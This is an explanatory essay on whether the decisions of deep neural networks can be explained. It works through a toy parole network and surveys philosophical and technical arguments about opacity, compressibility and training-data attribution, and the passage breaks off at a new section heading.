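# Can the decisions of deep neural networks be explained? The claim that they cannot in principle, and the case for reducing learned behaviour to simpler steps

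## What it means to call a neural network's decision unexplainable

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. People design the program's general layout, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. A deep network does its arithmetic in many successive layers, and the largest ones have billions of these numbers. Someone who can inspect all of them may still be unable to say why the network gave one answer rather than another. This problem is called opacity, and it matters most when an output affects a person's life, as with a diagnosis, a loan or a prison term. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether opacity is a permanent limit or the result of too little time and too few tools.

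In February 2017 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* on Slate Star Codex, about a conference he had attended in California the month before. Speakers there repeatedly complained that most machine-learning systems cannot give reasons for their choices, and that people find it difficult to work out those reasons from the connections inside the systems. Alexander illustrated the pessimistic view with an imagined prison inmate who asks why he did not get parole and is told that "nobody knows and it's impossible to find out even in principle". He thought this would be hard to accept even if the system predicted reoffending better than any human.

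Alexander added that DeepMind, the company behind the Go program AlphaGo, employs a Go master to explain the program's decisions to its programmers. He didn't name the master, but he probably meant Fan Hui, a European champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2015 and then, according to MDWiki's *Fan Hui*, became an adviser to the team. The same conference produced a list of 23 principles for AI. Under the eighth, as reproduced by the legislative database LegiScan, any autonomous system involved in judicial decisions should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. If the answer to Alexander's inmate were correct, no neural network could meet that requirement.

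### A network small enough to work by hand

An invented network with two inputs is enough to show what there is to explain. It computes a risk score from a prisoner's number of prior convictions and his age in decades. It has two hidden units, called hidden only because their values are neither inputs nor outputs. Each unit multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. The score is computed from the two units' values in the same way, except that a negative total is left unchanged. The parole board refuses anyone who scores above 0.5.

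For a man of 25 with four convictions, the whole calculation runs:

- First unit: 1 × 4 − 1 × 2.5 + 0 = 1.5
- Second unit: 0 × 4 + 1 × 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which becomes 0
- Risk score: 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 = 0.7

The board refuses him. The nine numbers in these lines (1, −1, 0; 0, 1, −4; 0.4, −0.3, 0.1) are the network's weights, though specialists call the three constants biases. They stay the same for every prisoner. The two units' outputs, 1.5 and 0, are activations, which change with each case.

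Training sets the weights. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual rule, which is to measure the error on an example, calculate how quickly it changes with each weight, and move each weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. Suppose the man's record is in the training data and he did not reoffend, so the right score was 0. The squared error is 0.7², or 0.49. For the weight that is now 0.4, the slope is 2 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.1. With a step size of 0.01, the weight drops from 0.4 to 0.379. The first unit's three weights and the final constant of 0.1 also change. The other four stay the same because the second unit contributed nothing to this score. The size of each change depends on the values of other weights, since they produce the error together. The procedure then moves to the next record without anyone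 judging that 0.379 is the right value.

### Three things the prisoner might be asking for

The three lines of arithmetic are the *complete computation*, the full list of steps from input to output. If the board gave them to the man, it would be disclosing everything about how the score was calculated. He could check the sums, but he probably wouldn't feel that "0.4 × 1.5" had answered his question.

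A *mechanism* is a shorter account of which parts of the network compute what, and how they combine. In the toy case, the first unit measures how far a man's convictions outnumber his decades of life, and raises the score. The second measures how many decades he has lived past forty, and lowers the score. For this prisoner, the second unit contributed nothing. Neither description appears in the network, so an investigator has to propose each one and test it. One test is to force the first activation to zero and see whether the score falls to 0.1, which it does.

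An explanation can also give *reasons*, considerations that the man can understand, check and dispute. Here the reason is that four convictions are many for someone of 25. He would have got parole with three convictions, which would have scored 0.3, or with the same four at the age of 30, which would have scored exactly 0.5. He may find that one of the convictions belongs to another man of the same name, or object that nobody should stay in prison for being young. He may also ask why the standard should be one conviction per decade. Neither the computation nor the mechanism helps him there, because the standard comes only from the pattern in past records.

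Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, describe the gap between the first of these levels and the last. A bank that tells a rejected applicant that the algorithm's output was "no" has given a kind of reason but not an explanation, just as "because I said so" doesn't explain to a child why there is no second piece of candy. They hold that a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. They accept that, as a result, no single answer is sure to explain a decision to everybody. The third condition is too loose for a prisoner, because a roughly true story may leave out exactly the factor that he could have challenged. Anyone who offers him reasons should therefore also give him evidence of their *faithfulness*, meaning how closely they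 describe the process that produced the score.

The Go master in Alexander's aside worked at this last level. In 2016 DeepMind published commentaries on AlphaGo's games that Fan Hui wrote with two other professionals (*DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries*, *American Go E-Journal*, 2016). Such a commentator can say what a move achieves on the board, but what he says may not correspond to anything inside the program.

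### Where the opacity comes from

Some obstacles to explaining a parole decision would have nothing to do with neural networks. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, which Besold and Uckelman summarise. First, a company or a state may keep a system secret. Second, the people a system affects may lack the training to read its code, even when it is public. Third, the algorithms may be hard to understand because, at full scale, they optimise over a huge number of dimensions, which fits badly with human reasoning and with the meanings people look for. The first two could hide even the nine-number network above from a prisoner who cannot get the weights or cannot follow the sums.

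Different kinds of opacity need different remedies. Burrell made this point about algorithms, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies it to the governance of AI. A court can order disclosure, and a lawyer can hire an expert. Neither does much about the opacity that comes from scale, because the company's own engineers face that problem even though they can see every weight.

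Anders Søgaard's 2023 analysis, which Stein and Raidl compare with their own, begins by distinguishing two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its training data produced its weights. The prisoner may want to know why the network output 0.7 for his record, or why it weighs records as it does.

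Søgaard then examines five properties that other writers have blamed for making models opaque. He tests each one by adding it to a model that everyone agrees is transparent and checking whether the model becomes opaque. His transparent models are a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which combines simple probabilities that anyone can compute from the data.

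| Suspected cause | What it means | What the test finds |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Enough for inference-opacity: nobody can follow a tree with a million nested rules |
| Continuity | Values vary smoothly instead of being yes or no | Not enough: Naive Bayes already works with continuous probabilities |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs do not change in proportion to inputs | Not enough: decision trees are nonlinear, and so are tax brackets |
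| Instrumentality | Internal values have no meaning fixed in advance | Not enough: a compound quantity such as mass (volume times density) is easy to grasp |
| Incrementality | Training adjusts the weights a few examples at a time, in some order | Enough for training-opacity, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order |

The toy network supports this. It is continuous, nonlinear and instrumental, and a patient reader can follow it in a minute. Its training is harder to reconstruct, because the final weights depend on the order of the records. If we fix every weight except the 0.4 and train first on the man above, who did not reoffend, and then on a man of twenty with three convictions, who did, the weight ends at 0.38942, compared with 0.38855 in the reverse order. The difference is tiny after two records, but a real training run takes millions of such steps, and someone who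 has only the finished weights cannot recover the order that produced them.

Søgaard anticipates the objection that networks have all these properties together, and that the combination might have an effect that no single property has. He answers by pointing to other learning methods that are large, instrumental and incremental, yet that people regard as transparent, and he offers the bold conjecture that no small model is inference-opaque. He does not claim to have proved that size is the only cause. His definitions also depend on what experts can say "upon inspection", which is a modest standard. A biologist who could say nothing about a cell by looking at it might say a good deal after a year of experiments, and Søgaard's result leaves open how much similar work would reveal about a large network.

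Training-opacity is in one respect the harder half of the problem, because knowing the training procedure does not let anyone foresee its results. The procedure itself is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course on machine learning often have to program it themselves. But Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Koh and Liang in which a change to one training image, too slight for the eye to notice, flipped the trained network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. They argue that such sensitivity belongs to the way networks learn, so some opacity may be irreducible. By understanding, they mean here the ability to anticipate how training will go without running it. They grant that researchers who hold the code, the settings and the data have a complete representation of the process. With a record of the order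 of the examples and the starting weights, a team could replay the training of a parole network step by step, though this would take considerable computation.

### Impossible, or too hard

A neural network's decision is unexplainable in principle if an investigator with every weight, every training record and unlimited time would still fail to explain it. This is a much stronger claim than calling it unexplainable in practice, which means that finding an explanation would take more time, money or skill than anyone has.

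Writers often move from the weaker claim to the stronger one without an argument. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an article on AI in medicine, presents Burrell's third source as a case in which nobody can explain the system's reasoning in terms that humans understand, though it quotes her as describing only a "mismatch". In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) draw the distinction carefully and allow that small models may be transparent, but later assert that any system based on neural networks is opaque in both senses. They cite Søgaard, who instead says that every step inside a network is explicit and could be printed out, but that there are too many steps for a human to take in.

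Wood and Rebera list three possible grounds for opacity in principle. The first is that the relevant mathematics may not be known yet, which, as worded, is a temporary condition. The second is that a system may rewrite its own program while it runs, which an ordinary network with fixed weights does not do. The third, and the serious one, is that the layers of a network may have no meaning that humans can fully identify. Finding out whether this is true of a given network requires examining it.

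Alexander moves from "difficult" to "impossible" within three sentences, though he attributes the stronger word to an imagined official and mentions that various teams were working on the problem. Taken literally, the official's answer is false if explaining a decision means giving the complete computation, which anyone with the weights and the prisoner's file can produce. It could still be true if explaining means describing the mechanism. A large network's decision may sometimes rest on thousands of small considerations, none of which matters much alone, and then no account short enough to hold in mind would also be faithful. The answer could also be true if explaining means giving reasons, and a short account existed but only in terms that match no human concept. Both possibilities depend as much on the limits of the person receiving the explanation as on the network.

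The official's answer implies that nobody could ever learn why the network refused the man. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, replied that a network is complicated rather than hidden, since it is generally easy to write out the formula behind any choice it makes. Researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI, worried instead that people understand a mental ability only when they have reduced it to simpler steps, and that training a network to have the ability does not do this.

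## The case that no explanation is possible

The official's answer to the prisoner holds only if the complete computation has no shorter faithful account, or none that a human could understand. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for this in several ways. Some arguments start from the limits of human minds, and others from the complexity of the world or the way training works, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

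### Too many steps for a human to know

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote about computer simulations, which run through more steps than anyone can follow. He called a process *essentially epistemically opaque* to a being if that being, because of its nature, cannot know all the steps that matter to the result. Applied to a large network, the argument runs:

1. To explain an output, a person must know every relevant step that produced it.
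2. A large network takes more relevant steps than any human being can know.
3. So no human being can explain its outputs.

The second premise seems true. A network that uses each of a billion weights once does a billion multiplications for a single output, and someone who checked one per second without stopping would need almost 32 years. A being with a much faster mind might manage it, so the opacity depends on who is asking, but the prisoner still couldn't follow the computation.

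The argument is weak because the word "relevant" is ambiguous. Stein and Raidl point out that writers on simulation often leave it vague. Some count only the steps inside the program, while others include the choices that went into building it. If every multiplication is relevant, the second premise is true but the first is false, because people often explain mechanisms without such knowledge. A mechanic can explain why a car won't start without tracking the molecules of petrol. If only the steps that bear on the question are relevant, the first premise becomes plausible, but nobody can know whether the second is true before examining the network, because the number of such steps could be small or very large.

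### No short description

The number of relevant steps would stay large if a network's behaviour had no short description. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think this is likely for networks with broad abilities. They start from a contrast. The code that defines and trains an image-recognition network takes fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody the two researchers know feels that they grasp how it works. Their argument is roughly this:

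1. To understand a system in a meaningful way, people need a compact description of it.
2. A network that does well at a complex task must hold a great deal of information about the world, and much of that information has no compact form.
3. So people cannot meaningfully understand such a network.

According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a growing number of computer scientists accept the first premise, that to understand something is to compress it.

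Lillicrap and Kording support the second premise by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules, ranked by importance, never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. Counting only reasonable games, with 100 options at each of 800 moves, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰, and a fact that ruled out half would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. The useful rules also have a long tail, so after someone learns any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. Much ordinary knowledge is like this too. For example, no principle would let anyone work out that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns tend to hold them.

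They also cite attempts to shrink trained networks. As of 2019, researchers could not easily reduce networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier for a human to understand.

Lillicrap and Kording respond to the objection that physicists can learn most of what they need to know about a gas from its temperature and pressure, without tracking its molecules. They argue that this works only because the molecules are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past. In a brain, each cell may be unique and may carry traces of everything since birth. A network's weights resemble brain cells in this respect, since training sets each weight separately.

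This is a good answer to anyone who expects a handful of variables to replace a whole network. But Lillicrap and Kording think a useful description should let people write a powerful network by hand instead of training one. That is a high standard, and the prisoner is asking about only one decision. No short summary of an encyclopaedia can keep all its facts, but a reader can still find its few lines on balloons. Similarly, a network might store a huge amount of learned detail and use little of it for any one input.

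An explanation can also leave things out. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an account by the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, on which understanding involves focusing on some information and leaving the rest in the background. Someone understands a thing better if they can generate more information about it from less memorised information. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and an incomplete description can provide some of it. Lillicrap and Kording object that compressed approximations tend to perform poorly in complex domains. That is a problem for an approximation that has to play Go, but not for a commentary that only has to explain one move.

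Their own conclusion is hedged. They write that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, and that otherwise researchers might look for a proof that they can't. (A later section covers the theorems that exist.)

### Accurate or comprehensible, but not both

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) presents the same worry as a dilemma. He argues that an explanation of a complex decision either includes everything that contributed to it and is impossible for anyone to understand, or leaves something out and is inaccurate. He concludes that for certain decisions no explanation is both comprehensible and "100% accurate". He is mainly concerned with a future superintelligent system that acts in unrestricted domains, and he accepts that people can explain simple programs such as tic-tac-toe players.

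His example is a bank whose network uses a hundred facts about each mortgage applicant. A printout of all the facts and weights would be accurate but not very useful. If the bank names only the two most important facts, the applicant can follow the explanation. But the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have gone the other way.

Yampolskiy supports the dilemma with a theorem about compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits, but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one. For N = 3, there are eight strings and seven shorter ones. So no method can shorten every string without losing information. A programmer can write any network and its input as one long string, so some combinations of network and input have no exact shorter version.

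The theorem is correct, but it gives no reason to think the string encoding a particular network is incompressible. Most random strings are incompressible, but a trained network is not random. Whether it has a shorter equivalent depends on what training produced.

Yampolskiy's idea of an explanation is also unusual. He writes that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct, as when a chess program shows that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in 12 moves. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such results, notes that both his conclusions depend on equating explanation with proof. The prisoner wants an account of what led to the refusal, not a proof that it was right, partly because the refusal may have been wrong.

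The argument's weakest point is its demand for complete accuracy. Scientists accept approximate explanations, and they can measure the error. Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores above zero. For one applicant, a low income takes away 0.5, missed payments take away 0.4, and the other 98 facts together add 0.2, which gives −0.7. The bank can truthfully tell her that her income and missed payments led to the refusal, and that the other facts together had too small an effect to change the result. If the other facts had added 1.0, she would have got the loan, and an explanation citing only those two facts would have been badly misleading.

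The facts interact in a real network, so an investigator can't just add up their contributions. But she can change the inputs or activations many times and count how often the short explanation predicts what the network does. An explanation that is right 99 times in 100 is still useful even though it fails Yampolskiy's definition, but it may misinform an applicant whose case is among the other 1%.

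The dilemma then becomes a trade-off between length and accuracy. The trade-off is mild if two or three factors account for almost every decision, but if the factors have a long tail, like the rules of Go, every readable explanation will miss a good deal.

Yampolskiy also claims that some decisions of advanced systems would have accurate explanations that no human could completely understand, just as a small child can't follow a talk about DNA. That may be true, but we can't learn much about superintelligent networks from existing ones.

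### Computation that happens to work

Lillicrap and Kording think trained networks are complicated because the world is. Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), attributes the complexity to training. His argument relies on *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it.

1. Training keeps whatever computation gives the right results, whether or not anyone could understand it.
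2. Most of the computations that training comes across are irreducible.
3. An irreducible computation has no general explanation, only a record of its steps.
4. So trained networks typically have no general explanation.

To make training visible, Wolfram replaced the network with a grid of black and white cells, in which simple rules determine each row from the one before. Each position uses one of two rules, and these choices correspond to the network's weights. In one experiment he wanted a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. His training procedure repeatedly switched the rule at a random position and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

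The procedure reached the goal easily, in different ways on different runs. A few solutions were simple, but most looked like complicated behaviour that happened to stop at the right moment. Wolfram points out that a person can construct a simple solution by putting the second rule in one particular place, but the procedure normally misses it. When he trained a grid to compute a mathematical function, which took 50,000 random changes, he again found no recognisable mechanism.

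If this carries over to real networks, a network could do a simple job by a method that nobody can summarise. That would be a bigger problem for explanation than the incompressibility argument. Go may have no short description, but "last for 50 steps" does, and the trained grids mostly didn't use it.

Wolfram's argument may not carry over to ordinary neural networks. He only expects the computations in his grids to be irreducible, judging largely from how they look. That is weak evidence, since a process can look chaotic and still have a shortcut. His grids also learn through random changes, whereas ordinary networks learn by following the slope of the error. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report a widespread belief that ordinary training favours simple functions, although researchers have made this precise only in special cases.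 However, Wolfram also shows an ordinary network with about 100 adjustable numbers, trained in the usual way, whose intermediate values look just as confusing as his grids.

The best reply comes from Wolfram himself, who writes that any irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that allow someone to skip steps. Physicists found such pockets when they described gases without following the molecules. He is less sure that the pockets in networks will be ones people care about. For instance, a smooth fall in error during training is a regularity, but it may reveal nothing about how the network processes information. The prisoner needs a shortcut through the part of the computation that led to the refusal, and Wolfram's experiments don't show whether one exists.

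### Concepts with no human equivalent

Even a short mechanism would be of little use if we could not understand its terms. In *Beyond Human*, the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi (2020) argues that this problem is a basic feature of deep learning. She holds that two parties need some common experience or standard to communicate an abstraction, and that humans and computing machines have none. She concludes that their abstractions are *incommensurable*, so we cannot expect to translate the network's into ours.

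Fazi's main example is a handwritten zero. A person might notice that it resembles an upright oval. A network trained on thousands of scans detects complicated patterns of darker and lighter pixels, and she maintains that no human would or could have come up with the features it uses. She also discusses AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself, without human games.

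Fazi takes the idea of incommensurability from Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who in 1962 used it to describe scientific theories with no common language. Neither thought that such theories were impossible to compare. Kuhn also distinguished translation from interpretation. A term may have no equivalent in another language, but someone can still understand it by learning how people use it. Fazi uses this distinction to criticise research programmes that treat explaining a network as translating it.

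The distinction also provides a way round her conclusion. When investigators find a pattern of activations that no existing word describes, they can learn when it occurs and what it leads to, and then coin a word for it. Physicists did this with the spin of an electron, which isn't spinning in any everyday sense. This would be enough to explain the mechanism behind a decision, but it might not be enough to give the reasons for it, because a prisoner can hardly dispute a consideration that takes a month of study to understand.

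Her premise that humans and networks have no common ground also seems too strong, because both learn from the same world. Simon and colleagues describe image networks with units that respond to edges, much like cells in the visual cortex. They also review findings that networks with different designs, some trained on pictures and some on text, represent things more similarly as they improve. They warn that the likeness to brains is controversial and that the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure it. Even so, an edge is a concept people already understand. Fazi may be right about some of what networks learn, but nobody can establish that from the general nature of computation.

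### Behaviour that belongs to the whole

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more practical case in 2025. They argued that large networks are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from the interaction of a great many parts, so researchers should not expect to reduce them to simple mechanisms. They proposed starting from high-level behaviour instead. This argument rules out only explanations that build up from small components.

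An example Stein and Raidl take from ecology shows why someone might think so. The number of prey animals limits how often each predator hunts successfully, and each successful hunt changes the number of prey, so the individuals and the population influence each other. It is often impossible to derive a formula for the individual animals in such a system, but ecologists have equations for the sizes of the two populations, so the higher level, the population, is easier to describe.

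But those equations describe a simple mechanism. Predators eat prey, and the shortage of prey then starves the predators. The example counts against starting from the smallest parts, but not against looking for larger parts that interact in an understandable way.

High-level behaviour also doesn't always show what a network is doing. Suppose that in one state's records, prisoners with many convictions nearly always come from the same few districts. One network might refuse them because of their convictions and another because of their addresses, and the two would give almost identical results. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to construct unusual cases or look inside the networks. Simon and colleagues expect researchers to need several levels at once, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. They liken *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the parts and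 steps inside trained networks that produce their behaviour, to biology, the middle level. A later section covers its progress with language models.

### Whether training will ever make sense

Stein and Raidl argue that some opacity about learning may be irreducible. In their view, complexity limits how well anyone can understand complex systems in nature, and training shares the features that cause this limit. They conclude that the opacity doesn't come from a lack of access or from the limits of human minds.

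Part of Stein and Raidl's evidence concerns the starting weights, which engineers draw at random. In experiments by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, different settings for the random draw changed a network's error on new examples by up to 12%. Kaiming He and others found that a network learned with one setting and not at all with another. Stein and Raidl add that people have few principled guidelines for choosing the settings and often have to guess.

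They illustrate this sort of sensitivity with a formula from population biology that turns each value x into 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51, the value after ten steps is about 0.530. Starting from 0.52, it is about 0.996. This sensitivity can be explained. If we write x as sin²θ, the next value is sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle, and ten steps multiply a small difference in the starting angle by 1,024. Nobody has an equally neat formula for training a realistic network, but the example shows that people can understand exactly why a process is so sensitive even when a rough starting value isn't enough to predict the result.

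Simon and colleagues are much more hopeful. They agree that training is complicated, but stress that none of it is hidden, since researchers can record every weight and activation and repeat any experiment. They expect a theory that describes averages and totals, as physics does for gases. They see signs of such a theory in simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, in very wide networks, which behave more simply, and in patterns that recur across network designs and tasks.

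One of their examples bears directly on the guesswork that Stein and Raidl describe. Engineers have to choose the step size, or learning rate, and under the standard set-up the best rate falls as networks get wider. Theorists found a different way to scale the settings that keeps the best rate almost constant, so engineers can now find a good rate on a small network and use it on a large one.

The two papers draw opposite conclusions from a 2025 study by Jeremy Cohen and others. Stein and Raidl cite it for the difficulty of describing how weights change. Simon and colleagues, who include Cohen, cite it as a success because, for several training methods, a smoother and simpler process closely matches the whole course of training in realistic networks, provided that every step uses all the training data.

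There is no full theory yet, though Simon and colleagues hope for answers to the main open questions within a decade. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that networks are fully specified in mathematics and code, but finds that researchers can predict rather little about them from theory. Researchers know, for example, that more computing power tends to improve performance, but such regularities usually hold only in closely related settings. The law of gravity, by contrast, applies to both a falling stone and the Moon.

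The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Stein and Raidl are most pessimistic about following individual weights, and they suggest that coarser descriptions may be promising. Simon and colleagues want such descriptions, but they concede that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. It might one day predict how often a parole network makes mistakes, but it would not explain why the network refused a particular prisoner.

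### What each argument leads us to expect

Humphreys's argument is the hardest to test, because it would apply equally to a huge network whose mechanism could be described in a paragraph. The other arguments have consequences that investigators can check. Small networks trained on simple tasks are especially informative, because Lillicrap and Kording's argument allows them to have short explanations, whereas Wolfram's suggests that they usually won't.

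| Argument | What investigators should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressibility (Lillicrap and Kording) | On complex tasks, every short list of rules leaves out much of what the network does | A short description that predicts most of the behaviour of a network trained on a complex task |
| The dilemma (Yampolskiy) | The more complex the decisions, the more often readable explanations fail when tested | Readable explanations with a small, measured error, even for complex decisions |
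| Irreducibility (Wolfram) | No recognisable mechanism even on simple tasks, and different solutions each time training is repeated | The same compact procedure in networks trained separately on one task |
| Incommensurable concepts (Fazi) | Activations that match no human concept | Activations that people can name, or can learn to recognise and use to predict outputs |
| Complex systems (Hendrycks and Hiscott) | Findings about small parts that don't add up to an account of the whole | An account built from parts that correctly predicts what happens when someone alters them |
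| Learning opacity (Stein and Raidl) | Training runs whose general course experts still cannot anticipate | A theory that predicts the course of new training runs in advance, as Simon and colleagues expect |

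## The case that nothing is hidden

McCluskey replied to the pessimists on Bayesian Investor in 2017. He accepted that trained networks are hard to understand, but he thought phrases such as "black box" and "impossible to find out even in principle" obscured the reason. He wasn't sure whether the writers he criticised were mistaken or had only worded their claims carelessly, though he suspected that Alexander's remark had misled some readers.

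He first claims that any choice a network makes has an exact formula. His sample starts 0.79316x + 0.020733(0.85298y + 0.00555x + 0.24759z) and continues for 20 or 1,000 more terms. Such a formula is hard to understand mostly because the network encodes so much information, and partly because designers often have goals unrelated to clarity. He compares this to the tax code and to large programs whose creators were careless about maintenance. Finally, he argues that people can in principle trace the network's criteria back to human choices, mainly the choice of training examples, though he admits this is often impossible in practice.

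McCluskey thinks it should be fairly easy to argue that every factor that influenced the decision to refuse the prisoner looked somewhat sensible. He doesn't claim this would prove the network fair. The network might predict that orange-haired people reoffend more often than bald people, either because someone chose biased examples or because hair colour really is a useful indicator. He says telling these two causes apart requires more knowledge of the human mind than the AI of the time could handle.

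### Five things people want from an explanation

McCluskey suspects that people reject the formula because they want an explanation to do several things at once, and have given little thought to whether it can. He lists five goals, where the thing to explain may be a decision about parole or a concept such as "chair":

1. To translate it into ordinary or philosophical language without losing any information.
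2. To express it without arbitrary-looking numbers.
3. To express it in a form that fits within human working memory.
4. To separate out what matters in one context and hide the complexity that exists for more obscure ones.
5. To understand it in a way that fully reflects the human intentions behind the classification.

He writes that some of these are at least as hard as creating human-level AI, and possibly harder, but he doesn't say which. The first and fifth seem the most likely to be that hard, since the first requires a translation with no loss and the fifth requires a full account of what people mean. He says only the fifth is both missing from the machine learning of 2017 and possibly important for human-level AI.

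The first and third goals conflict whenever a decision depends on a lot of information, which is Yampolskiy's dilemma again. But the prisoner doesn't need an explanation that meets all five goals. One that met only the third and fourth would give him a short account of what mattered in his case.

### What the formula leaves out

For networks built from units like those in the toy risk network, the formula for a single decision is even simpler than McCluskey's sample. Once an investigator knows which units output zero, the rest is multiplication and addition, which simplifies to one weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For the man of 25 with four convictions, the sum is 0.4 × convictions − 0.4 × decades + 0.1. For a parole network that used 20 facts about each prisoner, the formula for each decision would have 20 weights and a constant, however many hidden units the network had.

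This sum is exact, but it applies only to cases in which the same units are at zero. For a man of 50 with six convictions it gives 0.5, but the toy network's actual score is 0.2 because the second unit now contributes. A large network can have an enormous number of these regions, each with its own sum. The formula for one prisoner doesn't explain how they fit together, as a mechanism would. If the inputs are the dots in a photograph, even one sum is useless to most people because it has a separate term for every dot.

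A list of sensible factors doesn't amount to reasons either. Suppose a network raises the score of anyone who has completed a drug course, because in the old records only prisoners with serious addictions took one. A drug course is a sensible factor to consider, so it would pass McCluskey's test, but the prisoner would be right to object to how the network used it.

McCluskey would probably answer that the missing part was never inside the network. He writes that we imagine something nicer-looking because, for any particular decision, we have sophisticated models of human intentions and a lot of context that lets us dismiss some considerations as irrelevant. He also says his own experiments, mostly in the early 1990s, suggested that neural networks reflect how humans implement concepts. People also use concepts they can't define exactly, such as "chair".

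This is persuasive about the first and fifth goals, but less so about the fourth. Someone has to investigate a network to find out which of its parts mattered to one decision. The tax code is easier in this respect because its drafters divided it into numbered provisions that each apply in stated circumstances, so an adviser can tell a client which two or three provisions raised her bill. A network comes without such divisions, and investigators have to discover whether it has parts they can treat the same way.

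### Tracing a decision to its training examples

McCluskey's claim about training examples has become a field of research called training-data attribution. Its usual question is how an output would change if engineers removed one example and trained the network again. To answer this directly they would have to retrain once per example, which is out of the question for a large language model. *Influence functions*, a technique that Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining:

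influence = (slope of the error on the output in question) × (inverse of the curvature) × (slope of the error on the training example)

The slopes are the same kind that training uses to adjust the weights. The curvature measures how sharply the average training error rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

A model with one weight shows how the estimate works. Suppose the weight is the predicted reoffending rate for prisoners, and the model learns it from four records, two of men who reoffended (1) and two of men who didn't (0). Training sets the weight to 0.5. Without one of the reoffenders, it would be 1/3, a fall of 0.167. The formula estimates the fall as 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125, because that record is 0.5 away from the weight and is one of four. With 1,000 records, split equally, the estimate differs from the true fall by about 0.1 per cent.

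The formula fits real networks less well. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, but engineers usually stop earlier, and the standard corrections change what the formula measures. Removing one example can also be the wrong test. If a network learns the same thing from twenty nearly identical records, removing any one of them may change nothing.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the examples these methods pick out are the ones that taught a model what it knows. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each grammatical pattern or set of facts, they trained one model on all the text and another on the same text without the relevant sentences. If only the first model learned the pattern or facts, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good method should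 rank them highly.

The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the right pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, although many of the other examples were related, such as "The boy hurt his knee". For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects, and only 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. An ordinary keyword search, which doesn't use the model, found the reflexives perfectly but did worse on facts.

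The tests on facts also cast doubt on the idea that a responsible example always exists. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, the Wikipedia model's accuracy on those facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. Their filter may have missed some mentions, or the model may have pieced the facts together from other text. In the Wikipedia models, 66% of the examples that one method ranked highest named only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France.

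Larger models don't seem to make the task easy. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights in which documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), benchmarks give conflicting results on whether methods based on slopes beat keyword search. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call the task a "fundamental open problem". Their method adjusts a trained model slightly towards and away from a given output, then measures which training texts the model predicts better or worse. They report that it outperforms earlier methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that, with several methods available, someone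 acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports the claim they want to make.

A parole network trained on a few thousand records would be much easier to study, because its owners could retrain it without each record in turn. They might then be able to tell the prisoner which past cases raised his score, and he could point out how he differs from those men. But they might not find that anyone decided what counts as dangerous, because the only human choice may have been to use the whole archive.

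### People can't see their own workings either

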